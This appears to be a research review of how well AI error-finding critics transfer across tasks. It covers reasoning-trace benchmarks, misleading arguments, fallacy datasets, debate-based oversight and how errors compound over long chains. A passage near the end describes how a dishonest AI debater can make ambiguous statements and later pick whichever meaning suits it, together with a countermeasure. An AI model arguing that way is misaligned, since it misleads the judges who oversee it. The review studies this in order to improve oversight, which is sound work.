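Tyen and colleagues trained a critic on four of the five BIG-Bench Mistake tasks and tested it on the fifth, holding out each task in turn. The critic was PaLM 2 Otter, a much smaller model than PaLM 2 Unicorn, which had written the traces. As before, the critic had to identify the first wrong step or report that there was none. They compared the trained Otter with Unicorn, which was given three worked examples in its prompt and the whole trace at once.

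The table also shows Unicorn's scores when it judged each step separately, and the scores a critic would get by always answering "no mistake". All figures are percentages.

| Held-out task | Trained Otter | Unicorn, whole trace | Difference | Unicorn, each step | Always "no mistake" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 22.33 | 11.67 | +10.66 | 16.33 | 11.3 |
| Tracking objects | 37.67 | 18.00 | +19.67 | 28.00 | 13.3 |
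| Logical deduction | 6.00 | 6.67 | −0.67 | 38.00 | 2.0 |
| Arithmetic | 26.00 | 22.00 | +4.00 | 21.67 | 20.7 |
| Brackets | 33.57 | 10.98 | +22.59 | 14.36 | 7.9 or 34.1 |
| Average | 25.1 | 13.9 | +11.3 | 23.7 | |

Otter did better on four of the five tasks. (The paper gives the difference for word sorting as 11.66, but the two scores differ by 10.66.) Tyen and colleagues conclude that a small classifier can find kinds of mistakes it was not trained on, though they think it needs more data.

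The comparison is weaker than it looks because Otter and Unicorn are different models, and reading the whole trace was Unicorn's worst method. When Unicorn judged each step, its average rose to 23.7%, close to Otter's 25.1%. With that method, Unicorn scored 38% on logical deduction, compared with 6% for Otter.

The largest gain, on brackets, may not be real, because the two scores seem to come from different sets of traces. Tyen and colleagues have two versions of the bracket set. The full one has 986 traces, 34% of them without a mistake, and a smaller sample has 592, only 8% of them without a mistake. Unicorn's 10.98% matches 65 out of 592. Otter's 33.57% matches 331 out of 986 but no whole number out of 592. Otter's score therefore seems to come from the full set, where a critic that never reported a mistake would have scored slightly higher.

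The best evidence of transfer comes from word sorting and object tracking, where Otter scored 11 and 24 points more than a critic that never reports a mistake. It also beat Unicorn's step-by-step verdicts on these tasks. Even so, Unicorn reached 56% on object tracking when it wrote out its reasoning before each verdict. The paper gives no score for Otter before training or after training on the target task, so it is impossible to calculate how much of Otter's skill transferred.

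Otter was also too inaccurate to be useful for correcting traces, scoring 38% at best. Tyen and colleagues simulated critics of varying accuracy and had Unicorn redo the step that each critic marked as the mistake. For most tasks, the gain from fixing wrong answers outweighed the loss from making right ones wrong once the critic was correct about 60% to 70% of the time.

### From easier problems to harder ones

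*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) proposes a way to supervise models on tasks too hard for people to mark. Researchers train an evaluator on easier tasks, where they can trust the human labels, and then use it on harder ones, either to pick the best of several answers or to supply the reward for further training. The paper reports that this helps models on the harder tasks without any human labels for them. But an evaluator can pick good answers without knowing where the bad ones go wrong, so a test of error identification has to require the model to locate the error.

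*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models can find the first wrong step in a solution to a math problem. It contains 3,400 solutions by twelve models to problems from four sources. GSM8K has school word problems, MATH has competition problems, and OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH have harder ones. Experts with doctoral-level mathematics marked the first wrong step in each solution. The researchers kept a solution only if three experts, out of at most five, gave the same verdict. They discarded about 30% of the solutions, probably including some of the hardest to judge.

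They score a critic by

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

where a is the share of flawed solutions in which it names the right step, and b is the share of sound solutions that it accepts. This differs from the F1 used for the studies above, which combines precision and recall. A critic that never reports an error scores 0, and so does one that always does.

| Critic | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
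|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, prompted | 26.8 | 25.7 | 14.2 | 12.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on PRM800K | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
| o1-mini, prompted | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |

The top two rows show the same 7-billion-parameter model before and after training on human step labels. The training problems came from MATH, and Zheng and colleagues removed any that also appear in ProcessBench. Training raised the model's score by 36.9 points on MATH, 36.5 on OlympiadBench and 31.6 on Omni-MATH, so most of the gain carried over to harder problems.

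Some of this gain may not come from better error-finding. The untrained model had to write a critique and give a step number, while the trained one had a new output layer that gave a verdict on each step. F1 also falls sharply when a critic favours one verdict. A critic that accepts 90% of sound solutions but locates only 12% of errors has an F1 of 21, so a better threshold alone could raise its score substantially. A stricter test would compare the trained critic with one trained on Olympiad problems.

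Skywork's critic scored about as high as the PRM800K critic on school problems but less than half as high on Olympiad problems. Its threshold may explain part of the drop, because Zheng and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best score on GSM8K and used it unchanged on the other sets.

The source of the labels may matter more. Math-Shepherd replaced human labels by having a model continue from each step many times and labelling the step good if the continuations often reached the right final answer. This method can give good labels to flawed reasoning that happens to reach the right answer, and the problem is worse on harder questions. The experts found a wrong step in 3.5% of solutions with correct final answers on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. A critic that has learned to recognise right answers would therefore look competent on school problems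 but miss many errors on Olympiad ones.

Human step labels still seemed to help in September 2026. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) presents a training method that beat an ordinary process reward model by 9.2% on ProcessBench with the same training set-up. But a Qwen critic with additional large-scale step labels had the best overall score in the comparison, and a critic trained on automatically generated labels did very badly. Easy-to-hard transfer can reduce the need for labels on hard problems, but these results suggest that it still needs good labels on easier ones.

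### Mathematical critics in other subjects

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VersaPRM*, tested critics trained on mathematics in 14 subjects, using about 150 questions per subject from MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level multiple-choice questions. Llama-3.1-8B wrote several solutions to each question, and the researchers used 16 of them in each vote. In a plain vote, the most common answer wins. In a weighted vote, each solution counts for as much as the critic's score for its worst step:

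weight of an answer = Σ minᵢ sᵢ

Here sᵢ is the critic's score for step i, and the sum runs over all the solutions that give that answer. If five solutions give B and the lowest step score in each is 0.1, while three give C and the lowest step score in each is 0.6, C is selected, with a total of 1.8 to B's 0.5.

They trained one critic, a version of Llama-3.1-8B, on PRM800K alone. They then trained it further on 84,098 solutions from all 14 subjects and called the result VersaPRM. The table shows the percentage of questions each method answered correctly. The last column is the first critic's gain over the plain vote divided by VersaPRM's gain, a rough version of the transfer measure.

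| Subject | Plain vote | Trained on mathematics | Trained on all subjects | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.40 | 65.40 | 68.87 | 46% |
| Physics | 58.53 | 61.47 | 64.87 | 46% |
| Chemistry | 58.67 | 60.47 | 66.13 | 24% |
| Biology | 75.38 | 76.38 | 80.00 | 22% |
| History | 49.20 | 49.87 | 50.67 | 46% |
| Law | 35.93 | 36.90 | 43.86 | 12% |
| Philosophy | 44.83 | 45.30 | 49.13 | 11% |

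Critics trained on mathematics helped most with mathematics and physics and hardly at all with law or philosophy. Four such critics from other teams gained only 0.2 to 0.7 points on average outside mathematics. Recchia feared this pattern when he asked whether skill at finding mathematical errors would carry over to philosophy and economics. In economics, the share was 18%. The figure for history is weak evidence because the critic's whole gain there equals one question out of 150.

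Even in mathematics, the first critic achieved less than half of VersaPRM's gain, so some of VersaPRM's advantage must come from something other than knowing the subject, such as practice with multiple-choice solutions or more training. To test this, Zeng and colleagues trained one critic on the mathematical part of their data and another on a random mix of the same size. The critic trained on the mix did better outside mathematics and slightly better within it, so even for mathematics, examples from other subjects helped at least as much as the mathematical examples they replaced. But both critics had already trained on PRM800K, so they may have had little left to learn from more mathematics. The mix also included the tested subjects, so none of them was held out.

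The labels for the new subjects came from Llama-3.1-70B, which had the correct answer and a written definition of a bad step. The researchers checked a small sample by hand and agreed with 83% of its "sound" verdicts and 70% of its "flawed" ones. Without the answer and the definition, agreement on the solutions it had called sound fell to 7%, so this labeling method fails where nobody knows the answers.

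Choosing the right answer also takes knowledge of the subject. A critic that knows contract law may favour the right option without finding a mistake in any solution. Zeng and colleagues found that a multi-subject critic built on Qwen's mathematical model did worse than the Llama version, which they attribute to the Qwen model's limited general knowledge. The low shares for law and philosophy may therefore reflect missing knowledge as well as a failure of error-finding to transfer.

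Transfer from mathematics to programming looks much better. *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (2025) compares process reward models trained on mathematics with ones trained on code. The two did about equally well on code generation, where the models trained on mathematics raised performance by 4% on average. The transfer measure would be close to 100%, but the gain itself is small. The paper also finds that inputs from the two subjects activate similar parts of the models. Mathematics and code both have explicit rules and definite results, so this is weak evidence about transfer to subjects that lack them.

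Critics that write out their checks may transfer better than critics that only give scores. *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compares the two kinds, trained from the same base models using only mathematics. The writing critic trained on 1,000 checks that QwQ-32B-Preview wrote for solutions from PRM800K, selected because their verdicts matched the human labels. Those checks contained about 8,000 step labels, while the scoring critic trained on 712,000. The writing critic still outperformed the scoring critic by 8% on a subset of GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and by 4.5% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

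The writing critic may have improved partly because it learned to stop and give a verdict, which would help in any subject. Before training, the models often gave no usable verdict because they repeated themselves until they ran out of space or solved the problem instead of checking the solution. Fine-tuning mostly fixed this, and it raised the smallest model's F1 on the harder half of ProcessBench by more than 70 points. Training on a task in the same format but without errors would show how much of the gain this explains.

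Other work stays closer to its training material. The code critic in *FunPRM* (2026), which treats each function as a step, improved results on two further sets of Python problems without more training. This is near transfer, although the paper calls it domain generalization. *GenPRM* (2025) focuses on mathematics and leaves code and general reasoning to future work.

None of the studies described here trains a model on marked errors from several unrelated subjects and tests it on other subjects both before and after training. Tyen and colleagues' design comes closest, but it compares different models, and its five tasks are all short puzzles with definite answers.

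### The same model on new documents

A study of fact-checking does keep the model fixed. Bai, Si and colleagues (2026), in *InFi-Check*, trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B to compare a claim with a source document. To build the 15,660 training examples, they had language models write accurate claims about news articles and Wikipedia pages, then had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet insert six kinds of error, such as swapping a person or place, or reversing cause and effect. Each model learned to find the relevant evidence for each sentence of a claim, name any error, explain it and correct it.

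Both critics also improved on all six test sets from other teams, which include answers from search engines, expert questions in fields such as medicine and law, and summaries of interviews and meetings. In these sets, a critic only has to judge whether the document supports the claim. Average F1 rose from 62.4 to 77.5 for Llama and from 72.5 to 83.7 for Qwen. Qwen's average was higher than those of four specialised fact-checkers (79.4 to 81.4) and a little below GPT-5's 85.9.

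Llama's gain is hard to interpret because the share of its answers with the required structure on the main test set also rose, from 24% before training to 93% after. Better formatting explains less of Qwen's gain, since its share rose only from 88% to 95%.

In the most informative experiment, Bai and colleagues trained a second copy of Qwen on the same 15,660 examples, but with less detailed labels, to answer only whether a claim contained an error. The table compares the F1 scores of both trained versions with that of the untrained model, which was prompted for the same yes-or-no answer.

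| Test set | Untrained | Trained on yes-or-no labels | Trained on full analyses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClaimVerify | 67.4 | 70.9 | 89.6 |
| ExpertQA | 60.1 | 64.2 | 75.7 |
| Factcheck-Bench | 74.8 | 69.6 | 88.0 |
| REVEAL | 86.2 | 76.0 | 90.0 |
| MediaSum | 76.9 | 74.9 | 80.4 |
| MeetingBank | 76.1 | 63.5 | 78.5 |
| Average | 73.6 | 69.9 | 83.7 |

Training on yes-or-no labels raised balanced accuracy on InFi-Check's own test set from 51% to 83%, but it lowered the score on four of the six outside sets. A critic can evidently get better at detecting errors in material like its training data while getting worse elsewhere. Training the same model on full analyses of the same errors in the same documents avoided this.

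Training on explanations alone did not have the same effect. When Bai and colleagues trained Llama to give only a justification and a correction, without gathering evidence or going sentence by sentence, its average on the outside sets was 64.5, hardly above the untrained 62.4. The benefit seems to come from taking each sentence in turn and looking for its support in the document, which a model can do in any subject. Fine-tuning helped Qwen, but putting one example of the full analysis in the untrained model's prompt did not. Its average with the example was 72.5, slightly below the 73.6 it reached with a plain yes-or-no prompt.

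The ability to name the kind of error in a claim transferred less well. FRANK is a set of news summaries in which people marked real mistakes by summarisation models. The trained Qwen's balanced accuracy at telling flawed summaries from sound ones was 80.8%, up from 72.3% with a yes-or-no prompt. When it also had to name the kind of error, its balanced accuracy was 38.7%, compared with 28.0% before training and 92.3% on InFi-Check's own test set. Bai and colleagues point out that this scoring is harsh, because a summary can contain several errors and the model usually names only one. Still, the model recognised nearly every inserted reference error, such as a pronoun pointing to the wrong person, but only 24% of the natural ones.

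The critics also performed fairly well when a different model, DeepSeek-V3.2, inserted the errors. Balanced accuracy at naming the errors fell from 90.9% to 80.7% for Llama and from 92.3% to 81.5% for Qwen. The best prompted model, o3, reached 45.3%. DeepSeek followed the same instructions for constructing errors, though, so this test rules out reliance on patterns specific to GPT-4o or Claude, but not on patterns that come from the instructions.

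In all of these tests, the critic judges whether a document supports a claim, so even the successes are near transfer. None of the tests requires the critic to judge an argument without a source document to check against.

### Shortcuts in the data

A critic can do well in a new domain even if its error-finding doesn't transfer, as long as both datasets share a superficial feature that correlates with errors. In ProcessBench's MATH solutions, for example, 17.8% of the flawed ones have at least ten steps, compared with 8.9% of the sound ones. Flawed solutions also tend to be longer in the other three sets, and many errors come early. A critic that had learned to label long solutions as flawed and pick an early step as the error would therefore have some success on all four. PaLM 2 wrote every trace in BIG-Bench Mistake, so a pattern that tends to precede its mistakes could help a critic on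 a held-out task.

Shortcuts can also hide transfer. If a critic relies on a sign that is missing or reversed in the new domain, its score may fall even though it has also learned something general. This may have happened to the copy of Qwen trained on yes-or-no labels. Linear probes similarly lost much of their accuracy on new benchmarks.

Bai and colleagues looked for shortcuts by training Longformer, a much smaller text classifier, on their examples. It reached a balanced accuracy of only 25.7% over the seven labels, compared with 14.3% for guessing, and mostly predicted just a few of them. They conclude that surface features cannot explain their critics' success. But an 8-billion-parameter model could find patterns that Longformer missed, so this result is weak evidence for that conclusion. Hiding the source document would be a more direct test. An inserted error such as a wrong name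 can be impossible to recognise without the document, so a critic that still found many of these errors would have to be relying on something in the wording of the claims.

Adding inserted errors to the training data does not necessarily make a critic more general, either. Zeng and colleagues had a model insert 73,829 wrong steps, drawn from five kinds of error, into correct solutions. Adding these to VersaPRM's training set brought no significant overall improvement.

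Shortcuts are less likely to explain success at far transfer. Algebra solutions and medical case reports by different authors will share fewer accidental features than two sets of mathematical solutions from similar models might. If a critic trained on the algebra solutions then found overlooked drug interactions in the case reports, it would be very unlikely to be relying on a shortcut such as the number of steps.

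## Arguments that mislead without saying anything false

An argument can lead readers to a wrong conclusion without saying anything false, often by leaving out a fact that would have changed their minds. A critic that checks claims against a source document has nothing to reject in such an argument, because every claim is true. Detecting these arguments is one of the skills Recchia asks about in *Should we just be building more datasets?*.

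A misleading argument differs from a false statement, a fallacy, weak evidence and a one-sided argument. A false statement is wrong whatever the reader concludes from it. *MAFALDA* (Helwe, Calamai and colleagues, 2023) defines a fallacy as an argument whose premises do not entail its conclusion. The conclusion may still be true, as in "Most people wear seat belts, so seat belts must save lives." Weak evidence need not mislead readers who can see how weak it is. A report that a drug helped 7 of 12 patients, for example, includes the sample size they need to discount it. A one-sided argument gives only the facts in its favour, as a job application does. It misleads only if the missing facts would change the conclusion and the reader doesn't allow for them.

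Some definitions also require intent. *Beware of deception* (2023) defines a half-truth as a partly true statement that intentionally omits important details. Its example is an announcement that electronic gadgets are mandatory for an "e-census", which leaves out that the government will provide them. But a critic rarely knows what a writer intended, and a careless omission can mislead a reader just as badly.

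### An omission that reverses the conclusion

Suppose a newspaper compares two hospitals that perform the same heart operation. It reports that each operated on 1,000 patients last year, and that 905 survived at North and 756 at South. All of this is true, and most readers would conclude that patients are safer at North. The article omits that South takes most of the severe cases.

| | Survived at North | Survived at South |
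|---|---|---|
| Routine cases | 855 of 900 (95%) | 196 of 200 (98%) |
| Severe cases | 50 of 100 (50%) | 560 of 800 (70%) |
| All patients | 905 of 1,000 (90.5%) | 756 of 1,000 (75.6%) |

South did better with both kinds of patient. North's overall figure is higher only because nine in ten of its patients were routine cases. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

Checking the article sentence by sentence would not help, because the only false claim is a conclusion the article never states. Whether the article misleads also depends on the reader. An official planning follow-up appointments for the survivors needs only the totals and will not draw a wrong conclusion from them.

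Whether the article misleads also depends on facts outside it. If both hospitals had treated the same mix of patients, the same article would have been sound. A critic given only the article can't distinguish the two cases. Over many such pairs, its hit rate would equal its false-alarm rate, so its d′ would be 0 however well it reasoned. To do better, it must already have information about the hospitals or look it up.

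Yi (2026), in *RCMN*, defines a message as misleading to the extent that the interpretation it encourages differs from the one that the evidence and context warrant, whether or not its statements are true. Yi's example is a post with accurate figures for changes in a US poverty measure. It encouraged readers to credit Trump's policies with reducing poverty and to blame Biden's for increasing it, while giving too little attention to the pandemic and temporary relief programmes. Labels for such cases have to come from people who know the missing context, such as the experts who marked true but misleading sentences for *FindTheFlaws*.

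### Recognising named fallacies

Several datasets label bad arguments by type of fallacy. LOGIC, which Jin and colleagues published in 2022, covers 13 types and takes its examples from educational websites. One example, "She is the best because she is better than anyone else", is circular. A critic can see this fault without outside facts, so it is easier to detect than an omission.

People often disagree when labelling fallacies. Researchers commonly measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Helwe and colleagues cite a kappa of 0.79 for spotting personal attacks, but only about 0.52 for a study of eight fallacies in online discussions. They argue that some of the disagreement is legitimate. If someone predicts that a candidate will win the next New Hampshire primary because he won the last one, they may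 be assuming a causal link that doesn't exist or exaggerating a real advantage. The benchmark by Helwe and colleagues therefore accepts either label.

They relabelled 200 texts from scratch and tested 13 models on them without giving the models any examples. The best, GPT-3.5, had an F1 of 0.63 for deciding whether passages were fallacious and 0.14 for naming the fallacy. Random guessing scored 0.44 and 0.01, and four people who labelled 20 of the texts averaged 0.75 and 0.19. The model scores date from 2023 and are a poor guide to current models, but the human scores suggest that a model could reason well about these texts and still often disagree with the official labels.

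### Noticing what is missing

Early fact-checking models often failed to notice that they lacked evidence. *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2022) deleted parts of the evidence for a claim and tested whether models recognised that the rest was not enough. Accuracy was 63% when the missing part was a date, but 21% when it was an adverbial modifier, such as "in most cases". Training on evidence with parts removed raised F1 by up to 17.8 points.

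More recent models are still much worse at detecting omissions than false additions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested this on clinical notes of the kind that AI "scribes" draft from recorded consultations. Three audits by other researchers had found that omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors in such notes. Fox and colleagues took notes that they had checked against the transcripts and made flawed copies, each with one change. They removed a fact from 293 copies and added or altered something in 202. A model then read the transcript and scored the note.

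Across eight ways of setting up this judge, it scored the flawed copy below the original in 79% to 94% of cases when the flaw was an addition or alteration. For omissions, it did so in 50% to 63% of cases, and guessing would give 50%. When the judge saw one note at a time, none of the eight set-ups flagged notes with omissions reliably more often than complete notes. Rewording the prompt and taking votes changed how often the judge reported a problem, but didn't make it usefully better at detecting omissions.

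The researchers attribute this to the question "is anything missing?", which gives the model nothing specific to check. They got better results by having a model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. A pipeline that did this in separate calls caught 24.6% of the omissions with a false-alarm rate of 2.7%. A single prompt with the same procedure, written by an automatic prompt optimiser, caught 36.9% with a false-alarm rate of 6.2%. Both have a d′ of about 1.2, so the single prompt mainly had a lower threshold for reporting an omission. Neither method could handle a removed fact that the note restated elsewhere.

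This is fairly good evidence of a latent skill, since the right procedure brought it out without changing the model's weights. But the judges had a complete transcript to list facts from, and a misleading argument doesn't come with one.

For news, other coverage can partly take the transcript's place. *On Context-aware Detection of Cherry-picking in News Reporting* (Jaradat, Zhang and Li, 2024) uses other outlets' stories to find important statements missing from a given story. Its best model had an F1 of about 89% at recognising important statements. The method in *Latent Causal Void* (2026) also compares an article with its context, and writes out the missing fact. Neither method would work on an argument about something nobody else has covered.

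Yi tested models without such sources on 2,216 public claims that fact-checkers had investigated. Yi gave the models each claim with its speaker, date and some context, but not the fact-checkers' evidence. When asked to state what readers would probably conclude, Claude Fable 5 fully matched the reference answer in 97% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 91%. When asked to choose among six ways of misleading and "not misleading", they had F1 scores for omission of only 0.46 and 0.28, respectively.

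So these models could infer what a reader would conclude, but often failed to identify an omission as the cause. The categories may explain part of the difficulty, because the hospital article would fit "unsupported inference" about as well as "omission". The scores are also weak evidence about false alarms, since only 63 of the claims were not misleading. GPT-5.6 Sol drafted the labels, although people then checked them against the evidence.

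### Judges who hear a persuasive case

If a critic can't work out what an argument leaves out, an opponent may be able to supply it. Once someone tells the newspaper's readers that South took 800 severe cases, they can check that claim. Researchers test this idea by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and nobody replies.

The early results fit this explanation. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate beat consultancy when the judge could not see the passage under discussion, but by less when the judge could read it. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found smaller gains, or none, in subjects such as mathematics and coding, where the judge had all the information. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from debaters quoting evidence that the judge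 lacked.

A one-sided argument for a wrong answer can badly mislead a judge. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen-2.5-7B judged claims about Covid and climate. Both became more accurate when a consultant argued for the correct verdict and much less accurate when it argued for the wrong one. Debate produced smaller gains but made the judges more robust.

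Elasky and colleagues tested newer models on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed an answer and argued for it, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The judge could see both the problem and the proposed answer. Adding the critic helped in three of five pairings of models. The judge's F1, averaged over right and wrong answers, rose by 14.0 points with Gemini models, 15.7 with Claude Opus models, and 7.3 or 14.0 with one pair of Qwen models, depending on the prompt. In these pairings, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right answers they rejected stayed about the same. This is a gain in sensitivity, because a stricter threshold would also have made them reject more right answers.

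In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers. The judges also did much less checking of their own after reading a critique, and treated the critic's objection as evidence to summarise. With only five pairings, the researchers can't separate these two causes from general differences in ability. Rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single independent critique gave most of the benefit.

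These experiments give more evidence about finding errors than about resisting misleading arguments. A wrong program or puzzle solution contains a definite mistake and was not written to defend a wrong answer. A judge that rejects it may simply have found the mistake. A separate test is needed to measure whether a judge resists an argument made only of true statements, and a critic can help with such an argument only if it can supply the fact left out.

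### What fine-tuning adds

News headlines provide a test closer to the definition of a misleading argument. In *What's Left Unsaid?*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 6,000 news previews, each with a headline and a picture, and asked whether the preview gave a different impression from the full article. Two language models labelled every preview by writing down what a reader would understand from the preview and from the article, then comparing the two. The researchers kept only the previews on which both models agreed. Human annotators agreed with the labels more than 94% of the time, and their agreement on a scale like kappa was at least 0.81. That is much higher than for most fallacy datasets, but the selection had removed many unclear cases.

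The models under test could read the full article. The table gives the share of misleading previews and the share of sound previews that they flagged as misleading, with d′ calculated from these two rates.

| Model | Misleading previews flagged | Sound previews flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42% | 5% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 71% | 32% | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 76% | 4% | 2.5 |
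| Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking | 76% | 19% | 1.6 |
| 8B, fine-tuned on verdicts | 75% | 7% | 2.2 |
| 8B, fine-tuned on verdicts and reasons | 88% | 16% | 2.2 |

The reasoning versions raised more false alarms and had lower sensitivity than the ordinary versions of the same size, even though they were much better at locating mistakes in BIG-Bench Mistake traces. This suggests that a model can be better at locating mistakes in reasoning traces without being better at detecting misleading arguments.

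Fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter model on 5,000 previews raised d′ from 1.4 to about 2.2, so the model got better at telling misleading previews from the others. The version trained to give reasons catches more misleading previews than the version trained on verdicts alone, but the two have almost the same d′, so these scores show only that the first reports problems more readily. Li and colleagues prefer the version that gives reasons and suggest that training on verdicts alone encourages reliance on superficial cues. The training and test previews came from the same collection, so it is unclear how much either version would improve on other material.

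### When the dataset changes

Training on several datasets at once might teach a model what fallacies have in common. Alhindi, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2023), in *Multitask Instruction-based Prompting for Fallacy Recognition*, tried this by training T5, an older language model, on five datasets covering 28 types of fallacy. The table gives F1, averaged over the types in each dataset.

| Dataset | GPT-3, one or two examples per type | T5-large, trained on this dataset | T5-large, trained on all five | T5-3B, trained on all five |
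|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argotario (dialogue) | 39 | 14 | 59 | 64 |
| Propaganda (news) | 13 | 30 | 41 | 56 |
| LOGIC (teaching examples) | 22 | 45 | 62 | 66 |
| Covid-19 (posts and news) | 9 | 9 | 26 | 28 |
| Climate (news) | 4 | 4 | 17 | 20 |

Joint training helped on every dataset, most of all on Argotario. Part of the Argotario gain probably comes from repairing a failed training run, since T5-large trained on Argotario alone scored far below BERT, an older and simpler model that scored 38. Adding an explanation to each of GPT-3's examples did not improve its scores.

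Cherry-picking, the label closest to omission, remained difficult. The jointly trained models scored between 31 and 43 on it in the Covid and climate sets. Two annotators labelled the fallacies in the climate set and could see experts' comments on each passage, but their agreement (kappa) was only 0.47.

The experiment can't show transfer to new domains, because the training data included all five datasets. It can't measure false alarms either, because Alhindi and colleagues removed every passage without a fallacy, so the model only had to name the type of fallacy. A follow-up, *Large Language Models are Few-Shot Training Example Generators* (2023), adds examples written by GPT-3.5 but again uses all five datasets for training.

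The best test of transfer between datasets uses a simpler task, deciding whether a sentence contains an argument. In *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining*, Feger, Boland and Dietze (2025) took 17 datasets from sources such as presidential debates, medical abstracts and student essays. They trained four small models related to BERT on each dataset and tested them on the others. When a model was trained and tested on the same dataset, the best F1 averaged 0.79. When it was tested on a different dataset, 97% of scores were below that average and 62% were below 0.65. Guessing would score about 0.5.

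To see what the models had learned, the researchers deleted punctuation and words such as "because", "should" and "the". This removed about half the words and most of the signs that a sentence is giving a reason. One sentence became "increase routes people transport easily". Average scores across all the pairings barely changed for the three standard models, so they must have relied largely on the topic. The fourth model, whose earlier training had targeted arguments, lost 0.05. In one dataset, the labels depended on a few marker phrases such as "so" and "if". Models trained on it scored up to 0.96 there but at most 0.63 on any other dataset.

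Training on 16 datasets and testing on the 17th worked better, with averages of 0.63 to 0.66. If we take guessing as the untrained score, the best average keeps roughly 55% of the gain from training on the target dataset. Variety in the examples helped, as Recchia hoped it would for error-finding. Feger and colleagues point out that the datasets also define arguments differently, so some of the loss reflects conflicting labels. Larger models may depend less on topic words, but good scores on a single dataset would not show this.

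### Whether skill at finding errors should carry over

Arguably, a critic trained on errors should also catch misleading arguments, because every misleading argument has a gap between what it states and what the reader concludes. A critic that is good at finding invalid steps should notice that gap. In the hospital case, it would object that survival totals don't show which hospital is safer unless the patients were similar. That objection is correct and requires no knowledge of the two hospitals.

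However, the objection applies equally to the sound version of the article, in which the patients were similar. Most arguments outside mathematics have gaps that readers fill with reasonable assumptions, so a critic that flagged every gap would reject most sound arguments along with the misleading ones. A good critic has to think of a fact that would overturn the conclusion, check whether it is true, and decide whether it matters enough to mention. Marked errors in algebra give little practice at this, because algebra problems normally include everything needed to solve them.

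Deciding what matters is difficult. When Fox and colleagues had two leading models grade the importance of the same clinical details, agreement between them (kappa) was only 0.18. It was 0.66 with written rules, but for a different pair of models and different details. A critic may therefore need to learn what counts as important in each field, which would limit how much examples from other fields can help.

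The clinical notes also provide direct evidence that a model can be good at one of the two skills and poor at the other. Given the same transcripts, the same judges detected added and altered content well but rarely detected omissions. People may differ from models here, because physicians in a study by Biro and colleagues caught omissions about as often as outright errors. But nobody had trained the judges on marked errors for this test, so such training might have improved both skills.

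Transfer is the weakest of the three premises for misleading arguments. Prompts that list facts and check each one give some support for latency, and fine-tuning on headlines raised sensitivity within a single collection. None of the studies described here trains a critic on false statements or invalid steps and then tests it on misleading arguments. None of them trains a critic on misleading arguments from several subjects and measures how much better it detects them in a subject left out of the training.

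## Noticing that errors have accumulated

Someone can notice that errors have accumulated without knowing where they are. An accountant whose books don't balance knows that at least one entry is wrong, although it could be any of thousands. In *Should we just be building more datasets?*, Recchia treats noticing accumulated errors as a separate skill because each step of a long argument can look reasonable on its own while the conclusion is absurd.

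### How errors build up

Sometimes later steps carry a single early error forward, as in the algebra example that ended in x = 7. A critic that checks either later step in isolation finds nothing wrong.

Many small errors can also add up. Suppose each of 30 steps in a cost estimate makes the total 1% too high. No step looks wrong, but the result is 35% too high, because 1.01³⁰ is about 1.35. If each error were as likely to lower the total as to raise it, most would cancel, and the result would typically be off by only 5% or 6%.

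Finally, a term can change its meaning. A report on an online shop might use "customers" first for the 2 million people with an account, then for people who bought something last year, and then for people who buy every month. Each sentence can be true for the meaning it uses, but multiplying 2 million by what a monthly buyer spends gives a figure that is far too high.

Debaters can exploit such shifts. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes how a dishonest debater can make an ambiguous statement and later choose whichever meaning is convenient. When the debaters are AI models, Barnes and Christiano's remedy is to save a copy of the debater when it makes the statement, so that the opponent can later ask the copy what it meant. The copy doesn't know where the debate went next, so it can't adapt its answer, and the judge can see any contradiction with the debater's later claims.

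### The arithmetic of long chains

If each step in a chain is correct with probability p, and errors at different steps are independent, the probability that all t steps are correct is

pᵗ

With steps that are 99% reliable, a 100-step chain is flawless only about 37% of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same relation to work out how long a chain can be before its chance of being flawless falls to s:

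H = ln(s) / ln(p)

If each step is 99% reliable, the chance that a chain contains no errors falls to 50% after about 69 steps. At 99.9%, it takes about 693 steps, so a small gain in reliability allows a chain ten times as long.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, that reliability stays constant and that the model never corrects itself. Independence fails when errors cluster in hard problems. If half of all chains contain no errors and the other half have a 2% error rate per step, the average step is still 99% reliable, but about 57% of 100-step chains are flawless. Independence also fails when one error makes the next more likely, which doesn't change how many chains are flawless but adds errors to the flawed ones.

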